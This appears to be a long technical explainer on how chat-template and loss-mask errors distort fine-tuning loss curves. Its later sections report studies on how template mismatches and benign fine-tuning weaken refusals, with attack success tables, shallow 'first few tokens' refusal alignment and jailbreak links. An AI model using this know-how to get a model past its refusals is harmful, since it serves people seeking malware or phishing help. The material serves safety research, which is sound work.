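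Other faults cannot appear in the training loss, such as an application that later omits the assistant header or stops at the wrong token. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the true earlier tokens, including a complete header. Verma warns that a teacher-forced loss can fall while the model generates garbage by itself, and recommends checking its generated text as well.

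### How a long prompt hides the reply

When the mask includes the prompt, the reported loss is an average over two very different kinds of text. Take a prompt of 180 tokens with an average loss of 2.5 and a reply of 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The all-token mean is

(180 × 2.5 + 20 × 1.0) / 200 = 2.35

The table shows how this mean responds to two changes in the model.

| State of the model | Prompt loss | Reply loss | All-token mean | Response-only mean |
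|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| Reply loss halves | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Prompt loss falls by 4% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.26 | 1.00 |

Halving the reply's loss lowers the all-token mean by only 0.05, while a slight improvement on the prompt lowers it by 0.09. A developer watching the all-token curve would therefore prefer the model in the last row, even though it has not improved at replying.

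These lengths are realistic. In the reversed Alpaca dataset that Huerta-Enochian and Ko built, prompts average 179 tokens and replies 15.

The imbalance was worse in Jerome's drug-molecule data, where the only uncertain part of each answer was the letter A or B. A model that guesses between two equally common letters has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that token. With about 155 supervised tokens per example, going from guessing to perfect answers would lower the mean loss by 0.0045, which is too little to see in a curve.

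An unmasked prompt can also make the loss curve look healthier by making it steadier. Huerta-Enochian and Ko measured how much the training loss fluctuated over five-step windows, relative to its average, and found the least fluctuation when prompt tokens counted fully. This is probably partly because averaging over more tokens reduces noise. If token losses varied independently, a mean over 200 tokens would fluctuate about a third as much as a mean over 20. This can't be the whole explanation, because small prompt weights made the curve less steady than zero weight did, and the researchers found no obvious reason for that.

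### How template tokens make learning look fast

Template tokens distort the curve in a different way, because they are the same in every example. Suppose the mask covers 15 content tokens with an average loss of 1.2 and 5 unfamiliar template tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The mean at the start is

(15 × 1.2 + 5 × 3.0) / 20 = 1.65

The model soon memorizes the template tokens, since a batch of 16 examples contains each of them 16 times. Once their loss is close to zero, the mean is

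(15 × 1.2 + 5 × 0) / 20 = 0.90

The loss has fallen by 45%, but the loss on the content tokens has not changed. The final value is even below 1.2, which is what the loss would have been throughout training if the mask had included only content tokens.

The loss also drops steeply at the start of a correct run, while the model picks up the end-of-turn token and the style of the replies. A steep initial drop is therefore not evidence of a fault, and it is evidence of learning only if the developer knows which tokens caused it.

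Many training programs also report token accuracy, the share of supervised tokens for which the model's first guess is right. In Verma's example of a healthy 313-step run, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 and token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Verma suggests watching accuracy because the loss alone can mislead. But if the program computes accuracy with the same mask as the loss, both measures have the same fault. In the earlier example, memorizing the five template tokens could raise accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points.

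### Validation data with the same fault

Developers usually set some examples aside and measure the loss on them to check that the model isn't just memorizing. This validation loss seems independent of the training loss, but the data normally go through the same code. Write F for the faulty pipeline, C for the correct one and ℓ for the loss of a model with weights θ. Then the three quantities are

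- training loss: the average of ℓ(θ; F(x)) over the training examples
- validation loss: the average of ℓ(θ; F(x′)) over the held-out examples
- what the developer wants to know: the average of ℓ(θ; C(x′)) over the held-out examples

Training loss and validation loss can be equal while loss on the intended task is much higher. If the validation examples are processed with the same template, special-token or loss-mask error as the training examples, validation loss measures how well the model generalizes on the wrong task.

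Jerome's training script passed the training and validation sets to the trainer with a single formatting function, so the prompts were unmasked in both. A bug that deletes system prompts before the developer splits the dataset would also affect both sets.

A faulty validation loss can also lead developers to choose the wrong checkpoint (saved copy of the model), because they often keep the one with the lowest validation loss. If the last two rows of the prompt table were the validation losses of two checkpoints, a developer would keep the one at 2.26 and discard the one whose replies had improved.

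A masking error can also distort the choice of settings such as the learning rate. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes training a shopping agent from Qwen3-4B. The team tried three learning rates and chose the one with the lowest held-out loss. In a practice run, it had found that its masking code silently put the boundary of the assistant's text in the wrong place, and that the standard template function produced sequences that differed from the stored training data by about 20 tokens. The team replaced this code before the runs it reported. Otherwise, it would have chosen the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on the wrong tokens.

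### Comparing losses from two setups

A developer who suspects a mask error can't find the correct mask by training once with each and keeping the run with the lower loss, because the two losses are averages over different tokens. As the earlier comparison of header placements showed, a single model can have a loss of 0.33 under one mask and 0.58 under another.

A run with a faulty loss mask can easily have a lower loss than a correct run. If a 200-token reply with an average loss of 1.0 is padded to 1,000 tokens, and the loss includes padding that the model predicts perfectly, the mean falls to 0.20. Including repetitive prompts in the loss has a similar effect. Suppose a 180-token prompt contains 170 tokens of fixed instructions that the model has memorized. If the other 10 prompt tokens have an average loss of 2.5 and a 20-token reply has an average loss of 1.0, the mean over all tokens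 is about 0.23, compared with 1.0 under the correct mask.

The mean loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A reply with a total loss of 30 has a mean of 1.5 if it is split into 20 tokens and 1.2 if it is split into 25.

A developer can compare two masks fairly by scoring both finished models on the same tokens. Shi and colleagues did this in the LIMA comparison described earlier, scoring only the responses. The model trained only on responses had the lower training loss but the higher loss on new data. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) also scored only the responses and found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. Training on the instructions as well as the responses gave a slightly higher loss on the training set, VQAv2, but a lower loss on two unseen datasets. So even when two models are scored on the same tokens,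 the one with the lower training loss may be worse on new data.

Tran and Dang note that two different models can have the same average loss on the same data, so equal losses don't prove much either. For example, a model that almost never writes the end token has only a slightly higher average loss on long replies, as the earlier calculation for Llama 3 showed. It can make up the difference by predicting the other tokens slightly better.

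### Loss signatures of common errors

The table lists how each kind of error tends to change the reported loss, compared with a correct run on the same data. Most entries are inferred from the loss formula and the mechanisms in the earlier sections, because few people have published measured loss curves for these errors.

| Error | Starting loss | Slope | Final loss | Trace that can betray it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
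| Another model family's format | higher | steep at first | slightly higher | gap from a correctly rendered run |
| Lost system prompts | slightly higher | normal | slightly higher | high loss on the first words of replies |
| Doubled BOS | almost unchanged | normal | almost unchanged | usually none |
| Missing BOS | slightly higher in Llama models | normal | almost unchanged | gap from a run with BOS |
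| End token left out of the mask | almost unchanged | normal | almost unchanged | none in the loss |
| Padding included in the mask | depends on the padding token | steep | very low | loss varies with the amount of padding |
| Untrained markers, trainable tables | high | steep at first | normal | high early loss on the markers |
| Untrained markers, frozen tables | slightly to much higher | normal after a drop | slightly higher | loss on the end token stays high |
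| Prompt included in the mask | closer to the prompt's own loss | mostly reflects the prompt | higher, or very low if prompts repeat | too many supervised tokens |
| Most of the reply masked | unpredictable | noisy | unpredictable | too few supervised tokens |
| Empty mask | zero or NaN | flat | zero or NaN | exact zero and no gradient |
| Labels shifted twice | very high | falls, then levels off early | high | start far above the model's usual loss |

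Several of these traces don't appear in an ordinary log, so a developer has to count the supervised tokens or split the loss by token type to see them. The least visible errors are a doubled BOS token and a missing end-token label, although the missing label can leave a model unable to stop generating.

### When the loss does show the fault

An implausible starting loss is the clearest warning, because at the first step the model hasn't yet adapted to the fault. A model that guesses uniformly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, which is about 12.2 for gpt-oss's roughly 200,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues describe a run of gpt-oss-20b that started at 17.08, worse than uniform guessing, when it should have started at 1.48. The loading code had transposed a weight matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, but the matrices were square, so their shape didn't change. The loss then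 fell, and the run passed checks that covered only training stability. Someone could have caught the fault from the first logged loss only by knowing what that value should have been.

New special tokens can cause a similar spike. In *Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary*, johnhew reports that Gemma 2B gave almost all its probability to newly added tokens, so the fine-tuning loss started very high. In some models, all the trained tokens have strongly negative scores. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* explains that the Transformers library at the time filled new embedding rows with small random numbers, which give scores near zero. If the correct token has a score of −10 and a new token has a score of 0, the correct token's probability is below e⁻¹⁰ and its loss is above 10.

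The library now starts new rows near the mean by default, which prevents this spike but also removes the warning that the new tokens are untrained.

A starting or final loss can also be too low. If a custom training loop doesn't shift the labels, the model is trained to predict the token it has just read. It soon learns to copy that token, and the loss falls close to zero. A loss of 0.05 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 95%, which is implausible for varied replies it has never seen. It is plausible for short, fixed answers or after many passes over a small dataset, so the developer has to judge the loss against the data.

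A loss of exactly zero from the first step usually points to an empty mask, as explained earlier. The gradient norm, which measures the size of each update, will normally be zero or NaN as well.

Smaller faults show up only as a gap from a reference run. In Tran and Dang's clinical case, the generic chat layout raised the held-out loss 5.8% above the reference, while every training metric looked normal. After they corrected the faults, the two independent programs differed by 0.134% on average and never by more than 0.316%. The 5.8% gap was about 18 times the largest difference between correct runs. Tran and Dang used only one random seed, so they don't know how much two runs of the same program would differ, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

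*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a fault that also took a reference to recognize. The LoRA setup for fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B used a pattern of layer names written for an older architecture, and it matched only a quarter of the layers that mix information between tokens. The loss still fell, but not to the level of a standard model. After this and one other part of the setup were corrected, the validation loss was comparable to that of an earlier 8B model.

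An odd loss curve doesn't always mean the training is wrong. In one of Tran and Dang's runs, the held-out loss stayed at the untrained model's value at every checkpoint. The model was learning, but the evaluation code had left out the LoRA adapter.

### Published curves of faulty and correct runs

Researchers seldom publish the loss curves of a faulty run alongside those of its corrected version, especially when the fault is a template or mask error. Unsloth published one such comparison, a plot of Gemma with and without the BOS token. Tran and Dang plot their corrected runs but report only the size of the gap for the faulty run.

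The most complete comparison, in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), concerns two other bugs. One was in the training library DeepSpeed. When DeepSpeed processed a batch in parts and kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, only the gradients from the first part reached the optimizer. The other was the gradient-accumulation averaging error described earlier. The paper compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned with both bugs present, with each fixed separately, and with both fixed, using a separate training framework, verl, as the reference.

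| Setup | Average loss | Fluctuation | Gradient norm | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bugs | shifted | high | too low | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | shifted | reduced | too low | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | matches reference | high | matches reference | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | matches reference | low | matches reference | 54.0 |
| verl (reference) | – | low | – | 53.8 |

Each bug visibly changed the loss curve, but only a comparison with the correct curve showed this, because the faulty curve still looked like a training curve. The DeepSpeed bug, introduced in September 2024, weakened the baselines in several published papers before anyone corrected it. The optimizer bug clearly lowered benchmark scores, but fixing the averaging alone raised them by 0.8 points, which is no larger than the variation between random seeds.

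The bugs may also have misled researchers about which prompts Llama 3.1 8B could follow. Earlier papers used a simplified template for the model because it reportedly couldn't follow the full system prompt written for Qwen. When Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the corrected code, it followed the full prompt without difficulty.

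## How template errors change when a model behaves safely

The loss curve also doesn't show whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests. Developers teach a model to refuse much as they teach it to answer, by training it on conversations in its chat format. As with other abilities, this training doesn't guarantee the same behavior in another format, so a model can refuse a request inside its usual markers but answer the same request when it's sent as plain text.

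Fine-tuning can weaken refusals further, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. How much they weaken depends on the format the developer uses to train the model and the format people later use to prompt it.

### One model in five templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues ran the main controlled study of this effect in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, training a separate model in each of five templates. They tested every model in all five templates and repeated the training with three random seeds.

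| Template | What surrounds the question |
|---|---|
| Plain text | "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it |
| Alpaca text | a sentence describing the task, and Alpaca's headings |
| Plain chat | "Question:", inside Llama 2's instruction markers |
| Alpaca chat | the Alpaca text, inside the instruction markers |
| Safety chat | plain chat, plus a system message telling the model to be helpful but safe |

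To measure safety, they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plainly harmful requests about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that received a 5. The table shows this rate in percent, averaged over the three seeds.

| Trained in | Tested in plain text | Alpaca text | Plain chat | Alpaca chat | Safety chat |
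|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 11.75 | 16.25 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain text | 40.08 | 29.50 | 7.83 | 9.42 | 0.42 |
| Alpaca text | 17.17 | 57.50 | 4.92 | 11.00 | 0.08 |
| Plain chat | 34.08 | 33.50 | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca chat | 19.33 | 51.58 | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety chat | 29.50 | 63.00 | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

Training on maths in plain chat raised the attack success rate in that format from 2.75% to 11.00%. The same model's rate was 34.08% in plain text, without the chat markers, but only 1.08% when the test prompt included the safety message. When both the training and test prompts included the safety message, training raised the rate from zero to 18.08%, higher than the 11.00% reached when neither did.

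These rates aren't typical of all harmful requests, because Lyu and colleagues chose categories of requests that fine-tuned models had often answered. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the rate for the model trained and tested in plain chat was only 0.26%.

### Why one mismatch protects and another exposes

The attack success rate of the model trained in plain chat triples in plain text and falls to a tenth in safety chat, although neither template was used in its fine-tuning. Much of this difference existed before fine-tuning, when the original model's rate was 11.75% in plain text and zero in safety chat. Plain text and plain chat have almost the same wording, so the markers missing from plain text probably account for most of the original model's fourfold difference between them.

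Fine-tuning raises these starting rates by different amounts. The next table, calculated from the results above, lists the test formats in order of the original model's rate, with increases in percentage points.

| Test format | Original rate | Average increase, trained in other formats | Increase, trained in the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chat | 0.0 | 0.6 | 18.1 |
| Plain chat | 2.8 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
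| Alpaca chat | 4.8 | 10.2 | 41.7 |
| Plain text | 11.8 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| Alpaca text | 16.3 | 28.1 | 41.3 |

The third column rises in the same order as the second. Training in another format did little damage where the original model refused reliably, and more where its refusals were already weak. This pattern comes from five formats of a single model, but it offers an explanation for the puzzle. A mismatch protects safety if it moves the model to a format in which its refusals were strong and the new training didn't weaken them.

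Lyu and colleagues offer a related explanation on their conference poster. Learning maths in template A may "overload" the model's behavior in A, so that it treats every request there as a task to complete. In template B, the model can still use its new maths skill, but it also reads B's safety instructions.

The first half of this explanation mostly fits the data. In four of the five test formats, the most harmful model was the one trained in that same format. The exception is Alpaca text, where the model trained in safety chat was more harmful than the one trained in Alpaca text, at 63.00% compared with 57.50%. Overloading also doesn't explain why training in plain chat raised the rate by 22 points in plain text but by only 8 in plain chat itself, so the original strength of the refusals must also matter.

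We can test the second half by looking at what happens when training and testing use different safety prompts. Lyu and colleagues tried a template called Self-Reminder, which puts an instruction to be responsible before and after the user's question. The attack success rates on DirectHarm4 were as follows.

| Trained in | Tested in safety chat | Tested with Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1.08% | 0.17% |
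| Safety chat | 18.08% | 6.92% |
| Self-Reminder | 10.08% | 21.50% |

A safety prompt worked best if the model had seen no safety prompt during fine-tuning. Training with one prompt also weakened the other, despite its different wording. The model seems to have learned that safety prompts in general don't affect its answers, which was true of every maths problem in the training data. This supports the idea that safety instructions help only if the model attends to them.

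Some of the lower rates may arise because an unfamiliar format makes the model incoherent, and a useless reply can't be very harmful. The models trained on the two Alpaca templates solved only 6% and 7% of the maths problems in plain text, compared with 15% for the original model. But the model trained in plain chat still solved 30% in safety chat, so incoherence can't explain why it was safe there.

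Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model, an approach they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". Maths accuracy was about 3.5 points lower than with the safety prompt during both training and use, but the approach balanced safety and accuracy better than stopping the training early. They say they don't yet understand why it works.

### The tokens just before the reply

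Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked inside chat models to find where refusal is determined. They studied the template region, the template tokens between the user's text and the reply. In the fourteen-token example, these are rows 6 to 10, from the end-of-turn marker to the line break after "assistant". A model processes tokens from left to right, so the tokens in this region can carry information about the request, unlike those before the request.

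The experiments covered six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens. When the request was harmful, the models' attention shifted away from its words and toward the template region.

Attention alone doesn't prove that the template region matters, so Leong and colleagues also replaced some of the model's internal values as it processed a harmful request, using values from the paired harmless request. Doing this in the template region made the model much more likely to start complying. The effect was much smaller when they replaced values at the words of the request. They call this reliance on the template region "template-anchored safety alignment" and connect it to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

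This is a plausible reason why the markers matter so much in Lyu and colleagues' results. A prompt with the wrong markers, or with no assistant header, changes the tokens at which these models process evidence that a request is harmful. But Leong and colleagues used the correct template throughout and altered only internal values, so they didn't measure the effect of a template error. Models also have to rely on this region to some extent, because they always predict the first word of a reply from the last token of the prompt.

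### Other models and datasets

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and training data, mostly with a single training run each. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, with the safety prompt included in every test.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Trained with the safety prompt | Trained in plain chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, maths | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
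| GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, maths | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |
| Llama 2-Chat, general reasoning | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama 2-Chat, medical consultations | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |

Leaving the safety prompt out of training helped in every case, though by very different amounts. For the medical data, there was little damage to prevent. Mistral still answered almost a fifth of the harmful requests under the recommended method.

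Adding refusals to the training data reduced the damage, but the format still mattered. Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies into the maths data, and the model's compliance with harmful requests in plain chat fell from 11.00% to 0.25%. They then tried 100 requests that start like a maths problem and end by asking for something harmful. The same model complied with 14% of these in plain chat and 4% in safety chat. The added examples were short, direct requests, so they protected the model mainly against similar requests.

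Later studies confirm that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on versions of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that contain no safety-related questions. They trained with five random seeds. The share of 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the share rose much less, so new content or style in the answers seems to cause most of the increase.

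The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the model names in its links are those of the base versions. If the experiments used base models, we can learn less from them about how chat models lose their safety training.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that refusals have weakened in several families of open models, including with LoRA. Neither paper trains newer models in one template and tests them in another, as Lyu and colleagues did with older ones. The weakening of refusals is therefore well replicated, but the best evidence about templates still comes from models released in 2023.

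### When a safety message disappears

A bug like the one that deleted SmolLM3's system prompts could also delete a safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues' results show how this would affect Llama 2-Chat if a developer fine-tuned it on maths and meant to include the safety prompt during both training and use.

| Where the safety prompt goes missing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 18.08% |
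| In training only | 1.08% |
| In use only | 6.83% |
| In both | 11.00% |

In this case, every version of the bug would make the model safer. The result is less comforting for a developer who follows the recommended method, which relies on the safety prompt being present when people use the model. If the application drops the prompt, the rate rises from 1.08% to 11.00%. Some models depend on a safety prompt even without fine-tuning. Mistral's original rate was 4.50% with the prompt and 50.00% in plain chat.

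A safety prompt can also disappear without any change to the developer's code. Meta's software for Llama 2 originally added one by default, but Meta removed it in an update soon after launch, accepting some loss of safety in return for more helpful answers. The tokenizer for the MPT chat models adds a system prompt if the application doesn't supply one, so replacing the template can remove that prompt.

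Losing system messages does a different kind of harm if the training data are meant to teach the model to follow safety instructions. In such data, the system message often determines which reply is correct, whereas a maths problem has the same correct answer with or without a safety prompt.

Deleting the message can be harmless, or even useful, if every example calls for the same cautious behavior. Meta did this deliberately when it trained Llama 2-Chat, in a stage called context distillation. It first had the model write replies with a safety prompt s in place, then fine-tuned the model on those replies without the prompt. Training therefore pushed the model toward

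pθ(y | x) ≈ p(y | s, x)

so that it would behave as though the safety prompt were always there.

The same deletion does damage when different system messages call for different replies. For example, half the system messages in a medical dataset might identify the user as a nurse and allow the model to give drug doses, while the other half identify the user as a member of the public and instruct the model to refer them to a pharmacist. If a bug removes these messages, the training text contains both replies to the same question, with nothing to explain the difference. By the averaging formula from the SmolLM3 case, a model that fits this text perfectly gives the dose half the time, whoever is asking. If 90% of the messages had allowed doses, it would give the dose 90% of the time.

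An application that later supplies the right message must also rely on whatever the model learned about such instructions before this fine-tuning. These effects follow from the formula, and none of the studies described here measured them.

### How the template changes a model's self-descriptions

Templates affect more than refusals. Researchers who study AI safety often ask models about their own thoughts, knowledge or feelings, and Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested whether the answers depend on the template. He asked eight chat models of up to 9 billion parameters ten questions about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", ten times each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked every reply for disclaimers, such as "I'm just a language model", and for claims to have experiences, such as "I feel".

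| Model and format | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies claiming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat models, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Chat models, chat template | 53% | 1% |

With the template, all eight chat models gave more disclaimers and made fewer claims of experience than without it. The weights were the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the format.

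The models may have given fewer disclaimers in plain text partly because they talked about themselves less. Maczan also scored how much each reply referred to the model itself, from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 1.90 with the template to 1.27 without it. That is a drop of 33%, close to the 32% drop in disclaimers. This can't explain why claims of experience became so much more common, although some of those replies may have been closer to fiction or poetry than to an answer. One of Gemma's began "A ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

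In three of the models, Maczan also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished replies with disclaimers from those without. Adding this pattern while a model wrote in plain text raised its use of disclaimers to at least the level seen with the template.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text, pattern added | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
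| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

Adding a random pattern of the same size made little difference in Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimers by 25 points, which Maczan can't explain. The result for Qwen is therefore less certain. The experiment also doesn't show how the template produces the pattern.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports a similar instability in an OLMo chat model. The model described itself in three incompatible ways depending on how the question was framed, and an instruction that concerned only formatting reversed a third of its verdicts about itself. A researcher who leaves out the template by mistake may therefore conclude that a model claims to have feelings when it almost never does so in its normal format. Maczan argues that neither these claims nor the disclaimers the model gives with the template should count as literal evidence about what the model is.

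### Safety tests in the wrong format

A safety test's result can be too high or too low if the test uses a different format from the application. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 2-Chat on maths in plain chat and deploys it in the same format. The true rate on DirectHarm4 is 11.00%, but a test script that leaves out the chat markers would report 34.08%, and one that adds a safety prompt would report 1.08%.

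The error can also distort a comparison between a model before and after fine-tuning. Write r(A) for the original model's attack success rate in format A and r′(B) for the fine-tuned model's rate in format B. The difference between them is

r′(B) − r(A) = [r′(B) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(A)]

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning in format B, and the second is the effect of changing the format. If the developer tests the original model in plain chat and the fine-tuned one in plain text, the rate appears to rise by 31.33 points. Fine-tuning accounts for 22.33 of these, and the change of format for the other 9. If the second test uses safety chat instead, the rate appears to fall from 2.75% to 1.08%. The developer would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer, although fine-tuning raised the rate in all five formats.

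Even the ranking of two models can depend on the format of the test.

| Model trained in | Tested in plain chat | Tested in safety chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Safety chat | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The model trained in safety chat is safer than the other model in plain chat but far more harmful in safety chat. A developer choosing between them needs to know which format the application will use.

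The wrong format can make a model look safe by breaking its replies. If a model echoes the question or writes nonsense, a judge that checks for harmful content will count the reply as safe. A test that counts refusals will make the same model look less safe, because nonsense isn't a refusal, and will give a high score to a model that refuses everything. Seth and colleagues therefore report capability scores alongside refusal rates, and separately measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. Running the capability test in the same format as the safety test would reveal most broken replies.

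A gap of a few points between two formats may also be noise if each figure comes from a single run. Fraser and colleagues found that one of their Llama models fulfilled either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests after the same training, depending on the random seed. The largest differences in Lyu and colleagues' study are well beyond the variation they found between seeds. For the model trained in plain chat, the rates varied by about 4 points in Alpaca text and by about 3 points or less in every other format.

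A company that runs its own application can test the model with exactly the prompts that the application sends, including the system message. A developer who publishes the weights cannot control the prompts, because other people will run the model with their own templates and often without a safety prompt. Such changes raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral answered from 4.50% to half. A published safety score therefore means little without the template used to measure it.

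## How mask errors change what refusal examples teach

A fine-tuned model may refuse far less often than its developer expected, even when it is tested in the right format and its training data contained many refusals. The loss mask is one possible cause. A refusal example consists of a harmful request and a reply that declines it, and normally only the reply should count toward the loss. If the mask is wrong, the model can learn to write the request, learn to finish refusals but not to start them, or learn nothing from the example.

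### One refusal under five masks

In the table's example, the user asks for help with something harmful in 60 tokens and the assistant declines in 20, including the end-of-turn token. The table ignores other template tokens. The last two columns give each part's share of the supervised tokens, which is also its share of the terms in the loss.

| Mask | Request tokens supervised | Refusal tokens supervised | Request's share | Refusal's share |
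|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| All-token | 60 | 20 | 75% | 25% |
| Inverted | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| First five reply tokens lost | 0 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | – | – |

With the correct mask, the model learns to predict the 20 tokens of the refusal. It predicts the first token at the end of the assistant header, after processing the whole request. The request influences all 20 predictions, so the example teaches the model to refuse this kind of request rather than requests in general.

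If a harmful request has 60 tokens and the refusal has 20, computing loss on all tokens instead of only the refusal makes the request 75% of the supervised tokens. The request's share of the total loss is usually higher, because a stock refusal is easier to predict than a user's words. With an average loss of 2.5 on the request tokens and 1.0 on the refusal tokens, the request accounts for 88% of the total. The model still learns to refuse, but it also learns to write harmful requests. Predicting a request doesn't train the model to comply with it.

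All-token loss also reduces the refusal's influence relative to the rest of the batch. Suppose the batch contains one other example, a harmless 60-token question with a 340-token answer. The refusal makes up 20 of 360 supervised tokens (5.6%) under the correct mask and 20 of 480 (4.2%) under all-token loss.

An inverted mask can arise when one program uses 1 to mark tokens to train on and another treats 1 as marking tokens to ignore. The model then trains only on the request. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so the refusal has no effect on these 60 predictions. Replacing the refusal with a detailed harmful answer would leave every gradient unchanged.

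If the mask starts five tokens late, 15 of the refusal's 20 tokens still count toward the loss, and all 15 are assistant tokens. The first token the model learns to predict is the sixth, with the first five already in its context. The same error removes only 1.5% of the supervised tokens in the 340-token answer, so an average over a whole dataset would barely change.

An example with an all-zero mask contributes no gradient. If only the refusal examples have all-zero masks, perhaps because their requests are so long that truncation removes the replies, the run is nearly the same as one without refusals. In Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment, including refusals in the data reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11.00% to 0.25%. A developer who used that mixture with all-zero masks on the refusals would probably get a model that answers close to 11% of harmful requests,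 while expecting 0.25%.

We can derive the token counts and the effects on the gradient from the loss formula, but not how often the finished model will refuse. The refusal rate depends on what the model could do before fine-tuning and on how the training generalizes.

### Why the opening tokens matter most

The late mask loses a quarter of the refusal's tokens but probably much more than a quarter of its effect. Write x for the request and y₁ to y₂₀ for the refusal. The probability of the whole refusal is

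p(y | x) = p(y₁…y₅ | x) · p(y₆…y₂₀ | x, y₁…y₅)

The late mask directly trains only the second factor, the chance that the model completes a refusal it has started. As a simplified example, suppose a model starts to refuse 20% of requests and completes 90% of those refusals, so it refuses 18% of requests overall. If it completed every refusal it started, the overall rate would rise only to 20%. If it instead started to refuse 95% of requests, the overall rate would rise to about 86%, even with the completion rate still at 90%.

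Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where chat models differ from their base versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, then compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

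D = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary, p is the chat model's probability and q is the base model's. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were much closer to the base model's.

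The comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so some of the difference may come from the general style of the chat models' replies. In a second test, which isolates the refusal more directly, Qi and colleagues gave base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to output that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
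|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no words supplied, the chat versions produced harmful output for 0% and 2.1% of the requests. A base model can therefore come close to its chat version's rate when given the start of the refusal. The longest opening in the table is about as long as the text that the late mask excludes, so the remaining 15 tokens mostly teach these base models something they can already do.

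The later tokens of a refusal teach little because they are easy to predict from its first words, and a supervised token whose probability is already close to 1 has a gradient close to zero. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) concludes that later refusal tokens carry less information for learning, so the changes from training concentrate near the start of the reply even when the loss covers all of it.

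Training on the later tokens could still make the model more likely to start a refusal, because all positions share the same weights. The formula doesn't give the size of that effect.

### An experiment that weighted the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a partial mask over exactly these five positions. They wanted to stop ordinary fine-tuning from weakening refusals, so they limited how far it could change the start of a reply. Their loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by

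w = 2 / (1 + eᵝᵈ)

where d is the logarithm of the token's probability under the current model minus its logarithm under the original chat model. The weight is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it originally was. The constant β sets how fast this happens. The table shows the weight on a token once its probability has risen tenfold.

| Position in the reply | β | Weight after a tenfold rise |
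|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 0.89 |

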